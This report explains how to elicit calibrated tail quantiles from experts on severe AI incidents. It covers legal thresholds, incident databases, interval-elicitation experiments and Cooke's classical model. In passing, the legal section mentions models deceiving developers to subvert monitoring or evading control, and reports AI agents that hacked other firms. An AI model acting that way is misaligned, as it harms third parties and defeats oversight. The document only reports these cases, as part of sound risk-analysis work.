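# Eliciting calibrated tail quantiles from experts about severe AI incidents

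## Quantiles, calibration and what counts as a severe AI incident

Expert elicitation means asking experts to judge an uncertain quantity in a form that analysts can use in calculations. Engineers and regulators use it when the record of past events is too short to answer a question by counting. This is the case for severe AI incidents, because few have happened, the systems behind them change every year, and the ones that worry governments most have no precedent. Estimates of how often such incidents will occur and how much harm they will do therefore have to rely on expert judgment.

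A survey can ask experts for a single probability, such as the chance of a catastrophe by some date, or for quantiles. A quantile is the value that an uncertain quantity has a stated chance of not exceeding. If an expert puts the 95th percentile of next year's worldwide losses from AI incidents at $20 billion, the expert sees a 95% chance that losses will be at most $20 billion and a 5% chance that they will be higher. Quantiles near either end of a distribution are called tail quantiles, and for severe incidents the upper end matters most.

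To elicit an exceedance probability, the analyst instead fixes a threshold and asks the expert for the chance of passing it, as in "What is the chance that an AI incident kills more than 50 people next year?" A quantile question would be "What death toll does next year's worst AI incident have only a 5% chance of exceeding?" Let F(x) be the probability that the loss is at most x. The exceedance probability at x is 1 − F(x), and the 95th percentile is the smallest x at which F(x) reaches 0.95. Both kinds of answer describe F, so an expert with perfectly coherent beliefs would give consistent answers.

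The statement "there is a 10% chance of a loss above $1 billion" fixes only one point on the curve, F($1 billion) = 0.90. The losses above $1 billion might all be around $1.1 billion, or some might run to trillions, and the losses below it might be nothing or $900 million. If the same expert also gives a 5th percentile of $1 million, a 50th of $40 million and a 95th of $3 billion, a reader can see what the expert considers a middling year and how uncertain the expert is. These percentiles still don't specify how losses are distributed above $3 billion, so estimating the last 5% requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

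The credibility of these figures depends on the expert's calibration, also called statistical accuracy. An expert is well calibrated if true values fall within the stated ranges about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Suppose an expert gives a 5th and a 95th percentile for each of 20 quantities, such as next year's number of lawsuits over chatbot advice or the largest fraud that uses a cloned voice. About 18 of the 20 true values should fall between the two percentiles. If only 11 do, the ranges were too narrow and the expert was overconfident.

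Stanford's AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% on the year before, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. That implies a 2024 count of about 230. If an expert who knew the 2024 count had forecast the 2025 count in January 2025, giving 200, 260 and 340 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, the true count would have landed above the 95th percentile. That alone wouldn't show poor calibration, because this happens to a perfectly calibrated expert one time in 20. Judging calibration requires many questions with known answers, and there are almost none about severe AI incidents.

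### Frequency, severity and a mean far above the median

Annual harm depends on frequency, which is how many incidents occur in a year, and severity, which is how much harm each incident does. It helps to estimate the two separately because an expert may know much about one and little about the other. Cybersecurity analysts already do this with the Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a framework described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The analyst estimates distributions for how often attacks occur and succeed and for how much a loss costs, then combines them by simulating many possible outcomes.

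A small invented case needs no simulation. Say that AI incidents arrive at an average rate of three a year and that the number in any one year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate. The chance of exactly k incidents is then e⁻³ × 3ᵏ / k!. Most incidents are cheap and a few are ruinous:

| Cost of one incident | Share of incidents | Expected number a year | Contribution to mean annual loss |
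|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 90% | 2.70 | $2.7 million |
| $30 million | 9% | 0.27 | $8.1 million |
| $3 billion | 1% | 0.03 | $90 million |

The mean annual loss is the sum of the last column, $100.8 million. Under the Poisson model, the counts in the three rows are independent Poisson variables, so we can find the median by multiplying probabilities. The chance of a year with no incidents in the two expensive rows is e^(−0.30), or 0.74, and the chance of three or fewer cheap incidents is 0.71. The product is 0.53, so the total is $3 million or less in just over half of all years. The chance of no expensive incidents and at most two cheap ones is only 0.37, so the median is $3 million. The mean is more than thirty times larger.

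The same arithmetic puts the 95th percentile at $62 million, which is still below the mean. The total is below the mean in about 97 years out of 100, because nearly nine-tenths of the mean comes from an incident that happens about once in 33 years. An insurer that based its premiums on ten years without such an incident would charge too little, but would still profit until one happened.

If the $3 billion in the bottom row were $300 billion, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles would stay the same, because the worst case occupies only the top 3% of years. The mean would rise from about $100 million to about $9 billion. Two experts could therefore agree on all three percentiles and differ ninetyfold on expected loss.

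The mean loss can far exceed the median even when losses vary smoothly. Analysts often model severity with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The mean is then e^(σ²/2) times the median. If the 95th percentile is 100 times the median, σ is about 2.8 and the mean is about 50 times the median.

The Poisson assumption is harder to justify because it treats incidents as independent, and AI losses may not be. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon on the fear that one mistake by an AI provider "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", since thousands of unrelated firms run the same few models. A defect that costs a thousand firms $1 million each could be counted as a thousand small incidents or as one incident of $1 billion. The total loss is the same either way, but the choice changes the frequency of incidents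 and every quantile of their severity.

### Three legal definitions of a bad enough incident

A quantile is meaningful only if the quantity is defined. "The 95th percentile of deaths from AI incidents" doesn't specify which systems count, how much AI must have contributed to a death, or over what period deaths are counted. Experts who interpret these terms differently can give different quantiles even if they hold the same beliefs about the world. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Legislators have still had to choose definitions, and theirs are the obvious ones to borrow for an elicitation.

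*California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft; or evades the control of its developer or user. A frontier chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 60 people would meet the casualty threshold but probably not the rest of the definition. So "an AI incident that kills more than 50" may be considerably more likely than a catastrophe under California's definition.

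The same statute has a second category, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state. A single death or bodily injury can qualify if it results from a loss of control over the model or from unauthorized access to its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring also qualifies, even if nobody is injured, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An expert who assumes that a critical safety incident involves 50 deaths will estimate far too low a frequency.

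New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, originally set a different threshold. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives it as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the act, uses California's figures and nearly the same wording. An incident that seriously injured 80 people would therefore count only under the second version. Anyone who asked experts about "a RAISE Act incident" in the period between the two versions would have some trouble scoring the answers.

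European law sets a much lower threshold. The AI Act defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health. The definition also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance, reproduces this definition and counts hospitalisation as serious harm to health, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Another firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that the act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague.

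*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice provides a separate, voluntary reporting route for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, with a similar list of harms plus serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Rule | Human harm that counts | Property harm that counts | Time to report |
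|---|---|---|---|
| California, catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured in a single incident | More than $1 billion | 15 days, once the harm has occurred |
| California, critical safety incident | One death or bodily injury, by certain routes | Only through the catastrophic-risk test | 15 days |
| New York, as amended | Same two tiers as California | Same as California | 72 hours |
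| EU Code of Practice | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious harm", with no figure | 10 days for a death, 2 to 15 for other harms |

The thresholds for a severe AI incident differ by a factor of about fifty in deaths, and they also differ in financial damage. One survey question for AI experts paired 50 deaths with $100 billion, which is a hundred times the property damage figure in the state laws.

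Even with precise numerical thresholds, it can be unclear whether an incident counts as severe. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops an eight-step test for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and applies it to ten documented cases to find where classification breaks down. Cumulative harms were the hardest to classify. In one case, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Each image rates as a mild or moderate harm, but the millions together rate as severe or catastrophic. California's "single incident" wording has no provision for adding them up, whereas EU financial rules require firms to aggregate computer failures that share a root cause.

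Gomez and colleagues also describe "standing conditions", low-level harms that affect a large population and have no clear beginning or end. Their example is the roughly 500,000 people a week who, by OpenAI's estimate, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT. A model that multiplies the number of incidents by their severity can't represent such harms. An analyst can ask about their yearly total or an abnormal rise in their rate, but should not ask how many "incidents" there will be.

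Lawyers can disagree about whether a law covers even a discrete, well-documented event. In October 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future ones may not be. An elicitation that uses the legal definition is open to the same dispute, so it would do better to name in advance the person who will decide whether an event counts.

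### What the incident databases record

Two public sources come closest to a record of past harm. The AI Incident Database collects reports of actual and alleged harms from AI systems. Members of the public voluntarily submit cases, and editors filter and publish them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which adds no new cases, uses a language model to sort the database's incidents by cause and type of risk and to rate the severity of ten kinds of harm for each incident.

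An incident enters the database only if someone notices it, attributes it to AI and reports it. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors come from civil society, and that the databases lack buy-in from industry and government and often omit the details needed to learn from a case. Small harms and harms that stay inside a company are probably the most likely to be missed. If so, the counts understate how often incidents happen, and the recorded cases look worse than the typical incident. A rise such as the AI Index's 55% could reflect more harm, more use of AI, or more people watching for incidents, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

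Reviewers can also disagree about how severe an incident was. In a pilot study reported in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and rated them independently, following the same instructions as the language model. The study measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity, conventionally "fair", which means their squared disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce.

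The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels, and the study compared eight language models against those labels. Several models matched or beat the human score on severity without any change to their instructions. Four of the eight did worse than chance on the risk tiers of the EU AI Act. After the team rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human score on all five classifications.

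That is useful evidence that a model can replace a human reader at this job, but weak evidence that the ratings are right. A score of 0.31 is a low standard. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because their ratings were compared with a consensus, from which discussion had removed some of the noise, while each human's ratings were compared with those of another individual. The team also tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for scoring, so it plans to hold some incidents back for the next round.

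Problems with severity ratings are worse for tail quantiles. The MIT team warns that language models can bunch their ratings in a narrow band of the scale, which removes the extremes that a tail estimate depends on. If two careful readers cannot agree how bad an incident was, there is no firm value against which to check an expert's 95th percentile for "severity" on that scale. Deaths and dollars are better units where the reports contain them.

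The new laws will add official records, but these may not be very usable. California's and New York's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. California must publish anonymised, aggregated summaries from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Aggregate counts can help estimate how often incidents occur, but they will help little in estimating how severity is distributed unless the agencies choose to break them down. In Europe, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the main obligations for a large class of high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027, so reports may come more slowly there too.

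### Who needs the numbers

Developers who sign the EU Code of Practice commit to estimating "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk they identify, using at least "state of the art" methods. The Code's glossary defines that phrase as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as whatever developers themselves accept as best, and names no method. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 specialists, conclude that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. One obstacle they list is the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts.

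The Code also lets developers answer with a probability distribution, a grid of percentage ranges against ranges of damage in euros, or just the word "moderate", so a developer could comply without giving a quantile. The American laws are no stricter on this point. They require large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries, but a "foreseeable and material" risk might mean one chance in 20 or one in 20,000.

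A label like "moderate" is not enough for insurers, who need something like the mean loss to set a premium and something like a high quantile to decide how much capital to hold against a bad year. They have little data for estimating either. CSIS lists losses from AI systems that confidently produce false content, from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's error cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a spread of six orders of magnitude. But these two are very different kinds of event, and the list also includes a deepfake fraud and an unresolved defamation claim. Sorting the cases by kind would narrow the spread somewhat but leave even fewer cases in each group.

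Many insurers have responded by preparing to stop covering AI risks. State commissioners in the United States approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to reporting that CSIS cites. The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for the London insurance market, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and described most of the responses as "informed by views and opinions rather than data". Those underwriters were already doing expert elicitation, but without a fixed question or any check on calibration.

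## Experiments on how to ask for a range

An analyst can ask an expert for a 95th percentile in several ways, and the answers differ a good deal depending on the method. Psychologists and decision analysts have compared these methods since the late 1960s. In the usual experiment, people give ranges at a stated confidence, say 90%, for quantities the experimenter can look up, such as the population of a country. The experimenter then calculates the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value.

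### Extreme percentiles, before and after training

Much of this work goes back to Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated from 1969 as an unpublished draft. The participants were students at Harvard Business School who knew the basics of decision analysis. For each quantity they gave a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile, plus one very low and one very high value, which the experimenters described differently to four groups. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, give the share of "surprises", meaning true values that fell outside the two extremes:

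| Extremes the students had to name | Surprises if well calibrated | Actual surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | None, read literally | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | No fixed figure | 38% |

Changing the probability in the question made almost no difference to the answers. Students who named the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles should have had a tenth as many surprises as those who named the 1st and 99th, but they had nearly as many. They seem to have used one idea of "very high" whatever the question was. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) reports a similar result from people on a training course, who imagined driving a taxi to Heathrow Airport. One question asked for a journey time that they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and the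 other for a time that they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Whichever question they were asked first, their average answer to it was about 90 minutes. Their answers to the second question moved in the right direction. This was a single small sample, but it suggests that asking for a 99th percentile of AI losses instead of a 95th may make experts little more cautious, and that it is better to ask for both in turn.

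Alpert and Raiffa then ran three more groups. These students assessed ten quantities, received a long report on their results with the advice to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (a fractile is a quantile), and assessed ten more. Surprises fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups combined and from 21% to 9% in the third, where 2% would have been right. Schaefer and Borcherding tried longer training, giving 22 university students four sessions with extensive feedback after each, and surprises fell from 39% to 12%. Pickhardt and Wallace trained one group for five sessions and another for six, and surprises were still 20% and 24% in the last session.

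Some remedies failed altogether. Hession and McCarthy told 37 graduate students to make sure that the range between their 25th and 75th percentiles contained half of the probability. Most of those who then changed their answers made the range narrower, and the group ended with 47% surprises. Alpert and Raiffa tried to correct a few students' extreme percentiles by fitting a smooth curve to the three middle percentiles and reading the extremes off it. This produced just as many surprises, because the middle percentiles were also too close together. Extrapolating an expert's tail from the middle of the distribution can reproduce this error.

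There is also no single factor by which to widen everyone's answers. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (Gelman, 2025) quotes Alpert and Raiffa's warning that the error varied a lot between questions and between people.

### Naming a value or naming a probability

Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared quantile questions with exceedance questions in a 1975 experiment, reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues. Each group of seven to nine students assessed 20 quantities. One group named values at five percentiles from the 1st to the 99th, and 34% of the true values were surprises, meaning they fell outside the extremes. Another group gave probabilities for five fixed values of each quantity, answering questions like "What is the probability that the population of Canada in 1973 exceeded 25 million?" For this group, 5% of the true values were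 surprises. The rate was also 5% for a group that answered the same questions in odds, but 20% for a group that used a logarithmic scale of odds.

That is a large effect from a handful of people, and the fixed values may have hinted at the answers. Someone with no idea how many people live in Canada learns a little from being asked about 25 million. The experimenters knew the answers when they chose the values, but nobody choosing thresholds for next year's worst AI incident knows how severe it will be.

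Later work found a smaller advantage. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size represents a probability. Participants looked either for the value of a quantity that matched a fixed probability or for the probability that matched a fixed value. Fixing the value was slightly but consistently better for accuracy, precision and monotonicity (higher values always getting higher cumulative probabilities). It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. Two early experiments by Murphy and Winkler with weather forecasters point the other way. Five forecasters who worked with fixed probabilities were better calibrated than four who worked with ranges of fixed width.

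Exceedance questions have a weakness too, because the threshold can influence the answer. O'Hagan asked about 180 course participants for the probabilities that more than 2 million and more than 8 million people in England and Wales were Muslim in the 2011 census. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both. So a survey that opens with a $100 billion AI loss will probably get higher probabilities for a $1 billion loss than one that opens with $1 billion. Randomising the order at least lets the analyst measure the effect.

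The Swedish psychologists Juslin, Winman and Hansson compared producing a range with judging one that somebody else supplies. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) summarises their finding that people who must produce a 90% range make it too narrow, but other people shown the same range give it less than a 90% chance of being right. In 2004 the Swedish group turned this into a procedure. The participant states the probability that a given range contains the answer. If the probability is above the target, the next range is narrower, and if it is below, the next one is wider, until the stated probability matches the target. The final ranges were less overconfident than the ones people produced directly, but the benefit disappeared as soon as participants went back to producing their own.

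An interviewer could search for an expert's 95th percentile in much the same way, by proposing a loss, asking for the chance of exceeding it, and adjusting the loss until the expert says 5%.

### Separate bounds and bins

When people must give a whole range at once, they may use one set of considerations for both ends. In 2004, Soll and Klayman split the request in two. Instead of an 80% range, they asked for a number that the truth had a 90% chance of being above, and then for a number that it had a 90% chance of being below. The two formats are logically equivalent, but in a comparison at this confidence level, ranges requested in one go contained the truth 39% of the time, and ranges built from two questions contained it 57% of the time. Splitting the question helped, but the ranges were still far too narrow. The split format also suits the elicitation of tail quantiles, because its second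 question is a request for an upper quantile.

Haran and colleagues went further and made people consider every possible value. In their method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates or SPIES, the participant sees the full range of outcomes divided into bins and gives each bin a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. An algorithm then builds a 90% range. It starts from the most probable bin, adds neighbouring bins until the total is as close to 90% as it can get without going over, and takes a slice of the next bin to make up the difference. Three experiments compared this with simply asking for a 90% range:

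| Participants | Quantity | Hit rate, 90% range | Hit rate, SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 Pittsburgh residents | High temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| 116 online workers | High temperature in Washington a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| 334 people in a Pittsburgh laboratory | Years in which 16 US presidents first won election | 54% | 77% |

The Pittsburgh residents also gave separate 5th and 95th percentiles, which had the same 74% hit rate as the ordinary ranges. This is some evidence against relying on Soll and Klayman's remedy alone. In the third experiment, people who had already used the bins gave ordinary ranges about 21 years wide, compared with 16 years for people who had not yet seen them. Using the bins seems to have changed how they thought about the later questions, which the Swedish procedure had failed to do.

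The near-perfect 88% hit rate is weaker evidence than it looks because everyone in that experiment was forecasting almost the same thing, and the temperatures that counted all lay between 67°F and 73°F. Unusual weather that month could have made the same forecasts look badly calibrated. The questions about presidents are a better test because they had 16 separate answers, and on those SPIES still missed 23% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

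Bins are also harder to use for losses than for temperatures. Somebody has to choose them, and in the Washington experiment people who saw 20 bins gave narrower ranges than people who saw ten. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. The lowest bin, "less than 60", got an average probability of 7.7%, but when he split it into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", the two bins together got 10.4%. In the same way, an analyst could raise the probability of a catastrophic loss by about a third just by splitting the top bin in two. The top bin for AI losses also has no natural upper limit. Haran and colleagues treated their open-ended temperature bins as 10°F wide, which is harmless for weather, but a bin for "over $1 billion" could hold losses of $2 billion or $2 trillion.

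Hu and Simmons (2023) later tested whether writing out a full distribution reduces overconfidence, using predictions about sports games and other people's preferences. They found that it usually increased people's confidence in their predictions. Confidence in a single prediction is a different measure from the hit rate of a range, so this doesn't overturn the results above, but it does make it seem less likely that SPIES reduces overconfidence in general.

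### The four-step question and its rescaling

In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Speirs-Bridge and colleagues let experts choose their own confidence level. Their four-step question asks for a lowest plausible value L, a highest plausible value U, a best guess B, and the expert's confidence C that the truth lies between L and U. The last step asks experts to judge the range they have just produced, and people in the Swedish experiments were better at judging ranges than at producing them. In three studies, epidemiologists, public health specialists and ecologists predicted disease rates or the sizes of marine animal populations. After rescaling to 80% confidence, their ranges contained the truth 68% of the time on average. The four-step question did better than a version that fixed the confidence at 80% in advance, although the studies were small and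 the size of the benefit is uncertain. Analysts have since used the four-step question to estimate AI-enabled losses.

Because each expert chooses a different C, the analyst has to bring the ranges to a common confidence level S before comparing them. The usual rule moves each bound in proportion:

lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert estimates the cost of next year's largest fraud that uses a cloned voice. The expert gives a lowest plausible cost (L) of $2 million, a highest of $200 million and a best guess (B) of $20 million, with 60% confidence in the range. The analyst wants a 90% range, so S/C is 90/60, or 1.5. The upper bound becomes 20 + 180 × 1.5, or $290 million. The lower bound becomes 20 − 18 × 1.5, or minus $7 million, which is impossible because the loss can't be negative. The rule gives a negative bound whenever L is less than B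 × (1 − C/S), which here is a third of the best guess. Experts on severe losses will often give lowest values below that threshold.

Applying the same rule to the logarithms of the answers solves this problem. The best guess is ten times the lowest value and a tenth of the highest, so stretching by 1.5 turns each factor of 10 into 10^1.5, or about 32. The range becomes $0.6 million to $630 million. Gelman also widens ranges on a log scale. Zero has no logarithm, so this method works for the severity of an incident but not for a yearly total that may be zero.

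Even on a log scale, the factor S/C is a convention and has no basis in the expert's beliefs. It is exact for a flat distribution with B in the middle, where a range that is 1.5 times as wide holds 1.5 times as much probability. With a bell curve, the ends of the central 60% lie 0.84 standard deviations from the middle and the ends of the central 90% lie 1.64 away, so the right factor is 1.95. If the expert's uncertainty about the fraud is lognormal, the upper bound should be near $1.8 billion:

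| Rescaling from 60% to 90% | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, factor 1.5 | −$7 million | $290 million |
| Log scale, factor 1.5 | $0.6 million | $630 million |
| Log scale, factor 1.95 (lognormal) | $0.2 million | $1.8 billion |

An analyst who reads the upper bound as a 95th percentile can thus get figures that differ by a factor of six from the same answers. It would be safer to also ask the expert for the 95th percentile and check which of the three it resembles.

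The rule also stretches both sides of the range by the same factor, but the two sides may need different factors. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, estimated a separate factor for each side from the past answers of seven experts on space debris. For a new expert of the same kind, their model's typical correction multiplied the distance from the median to the lower bound by about 1.8 and the distance to the upper bound by about 5.1. Their method could also push a lower bound below zero, so they assigned any probability below zero to zero itself. Factors estimated from seven experts on one subject can't be applied to anyone else, but ranges that fall short mainly on the upper side matter most for severe incidents.

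### Typhoon losses

Hardly any of these experiments used quantities with a long upper tail. The closest match to incident severity is *Quantile Judgments of Lognormal Losses* (Wang and Wang, 2021). Participants saw the losses from past typhoons and predicted the loss from a future one, with losses following a lognormal distribution. Their 50% ranges were too wide, mainly because they put the 75th percentile too high. This underconfidence is the opposite of what Alpert and Raiffa had found.

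This is mildly encouraging for anyone who can show experts a record of past losses. But the same people might not put the 95th percentile too high. If the median loss is $10 million and the true 95th percentile is $1 billion, a lognormal distribution has its 75th percentile at $66 million. Someone who answered $100 million for the 75th percentile and $500 million for the 95th would overestimate the first and give half the true value for the second. People who underestimate how quickly losses grow in the tail could easily make both mistakes.

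Wang and Wang also studied what happens when an analyst combines several participants' predictions. The participants' errors were less correlated than they should have been, given how much data they shared. An analyst who took the low correlation as a sign of independent information would overestimate how much the group knew, and the combined prediction would be overconfident even though the individual ranges were not.

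### Why ranges are too narrow

The oldest explanation is anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. People start from a best guess and move away from it to set the bounds, but they don't move far enough. In their demonstration, people gave 10th and 90th percentiles for quantities such as a future value of the Dow Jones index, and these 80% ranges contained the true value only about 52% of the time. Anchoring also predicts different results when the experimenter supplies the value, because people then no longer start from their best guess, and Seaver's results fit this prediction.

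Some other results don't fit the anchoring explanation. Selvidge (1975) found that people who gave the three middle percentiles before the 1st and 99th had 8% surprises, while people who gave the extremes first had 16%. If the best guess pulls the bounds inwards, giving the middle percentiles first should have made the extremes worse. A defender of anchoring could reply that everyone silently forms a best guess anyway, but that makes the theory hard to test by changing the order of the questions.

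Juslin, Winman and Hansson proposed in 2007 that people give ranges that are too narrow because they recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative of all such cases. Suppose someone recalls four comparable incidents and reports the smallest and largest losses as a range. If the next incident comes from the same population, the chance that its loss falls inside the range is (n − 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of incidents recalled, or 60% for n = 4. The chance that it exceeds the largest of the four is one in five, so the person's "95th percentile" is really an 80th. They would need to recall 19 incidents for the largest loss to be a true 95th percentile.

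Small samples would also explain why people do better at judging probabilities. On average, a small sample of remembered cases has the right share above a fixed threshold but too little spread. This advantage is less useful far out in the tail. If 5% of incidents cost more than $1 billion, about 81% of people who each recall four incidents will recall none that large, and many of them may say the chance is close to zero.

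Limited memory can't fully explain the surprises, though. Brown (1973) gave 31 people 14 questions about future values of published statistics and printed the historical figures beside each one, so nobody needed to remember anything. Still, 42% of the true values were surprises, falling outside the range between people's 1st and 99th percentiles. On 11 of the questions, people would have had no surprises if they had copied the lowest and highest printed figures.

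A third idea is that people give narrow ranges on purpose because a wide one, such as "between $1 and $1 trillion" for an AI loss, is safe but useless to the listener. O'Hagan adds that people presented as experts may feel pressure to show their expertise with a narrow range, although experts who fear the consequences of being wrong may give a wide one. The early experiments offer little support for the idea that people narrow their ranges on purpose. Pitz (1974) had six people divide each quantity's possible values into three equally likely parts, then let them bet on their own answers a few days later. They strongly preferred to bet on the middle part. People who had knowingly made the middle too narrow would have bet on the outer parts. Pickhardt and Wallace found that offering course credit as a reward didn't change the number of surprises, so a simple lack of incentive to be accurate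 doesn't seem to explain the narrow ranges either.

### From students to specialists

Most participants in these studies were students, and many of the questions came from almanacs. Such experiments are good for comparing formats, because people with similar knowledge answer similar questions in different formats. If business students who have studied probability give the same answers for a 99.9th percentile as for a 99th, there is no obvious reason why knowing about machine learning would prevent this error.

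The absolute hit rates generalize much less well, because they depend heavily on the questions. O'Hagan suspects that researchers choose almanac facts partly because the answers are interesting. Such answers may also be unexpected, in which case even sensible ranges will often miss them. Two of Alpert and Raiffa's ten questions asked what proportion of the students preferred one thing to another, and on those two the surprises fell to 17%. A widening factor calculated from all ten questions would have made the ranges for these two too wide.

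Calibration varies among specialists as well. Murphy and Winkler's forecasters had close to the right number of surprises for the next day's high temperature, which they predicted daily and soon checked. In a study by Staël von Holstein, weather forecasters predicted rainfall and temperatures up to five days ahead, and had surprises 30% of the time when 2% would have been right. Experts on severe AI incidents get far less feedback than either group.

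Forecasts of AI incidents also involve chance, which almanac questions don't. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, call this aleatory uncertainty, as with a coin flip, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing a fact such as Mozart's birth date. The cost of next year's worst AI incident involves both, because experts don't know how likely large losses are, and even if they did, chance would still decide whether one happened. A specialist could be well calibrated about facts in the field and still give a poor 95th percentile for the year ahead, so an analyst who wants to know how far to trust a panel needs to test its members on forecasts as well as facts.

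## Cooke's classical model, step by step

The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book, is the best-known method for testing experts and acting on the results. The analyst asks every expert two sets of questions in the same format. Seed questions have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. Target questions are the ones the study is meant to answer, such as the cost of next year's worst AI incident. The analyst weights each expert's answers to the target questions according to that expert's record on the seed questions.

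For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the bins in proportions of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

### Choosing the seed questions

The method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions, so the two sets should be as alike as possible. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) says the best seed questions are forecasts in the experts' own field that can be checked soon after the interviews. Past facts from the same field and forecasts from a neighbouring one are acceptable, and past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort. For a panel on AI incidents, the number of incidents added to the AI Incident Database next month would make a good seed question, while the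 cost of a hospital cyberattack in 2019 would be a poor choice because it is a past fact from a neighbouring field.

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 in a study with up to 35 target questions, though they say this number comes from experience and not from research on experts' fatigue.

The method also needs quantities that vary continuously, which makes it hard to apply to counts of rare events. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower number the expert can give for the 5th percentile is zero, which would imply a one-in-20 chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. An expert asked how many AI incidents will kill more than 50 people next year might answer 0, 0 and 1, which leaves the bin between the first two answers with no width. The severity of an incident fits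 the format much better. The analyst could ask for a long-run yearly rate instead of a count, but nobody observes a rate directly, so it can't be a seed question.

### The calibration score

Let p be the vector of expected proportions (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and let s be the proportions in which the true values actually fell. The relative entropy of s with respect to p measures how far apart they are:

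I(s;p) = Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. I(s;p) is zero when s equals p and grows as they diverge. If the true values fall into the bins independently with probabilities p, then for a large number N of seed questions, 2N × I(s;p) follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's value. A score near zero means that a well-calibrated expert would hardly ever do this badly by chance.

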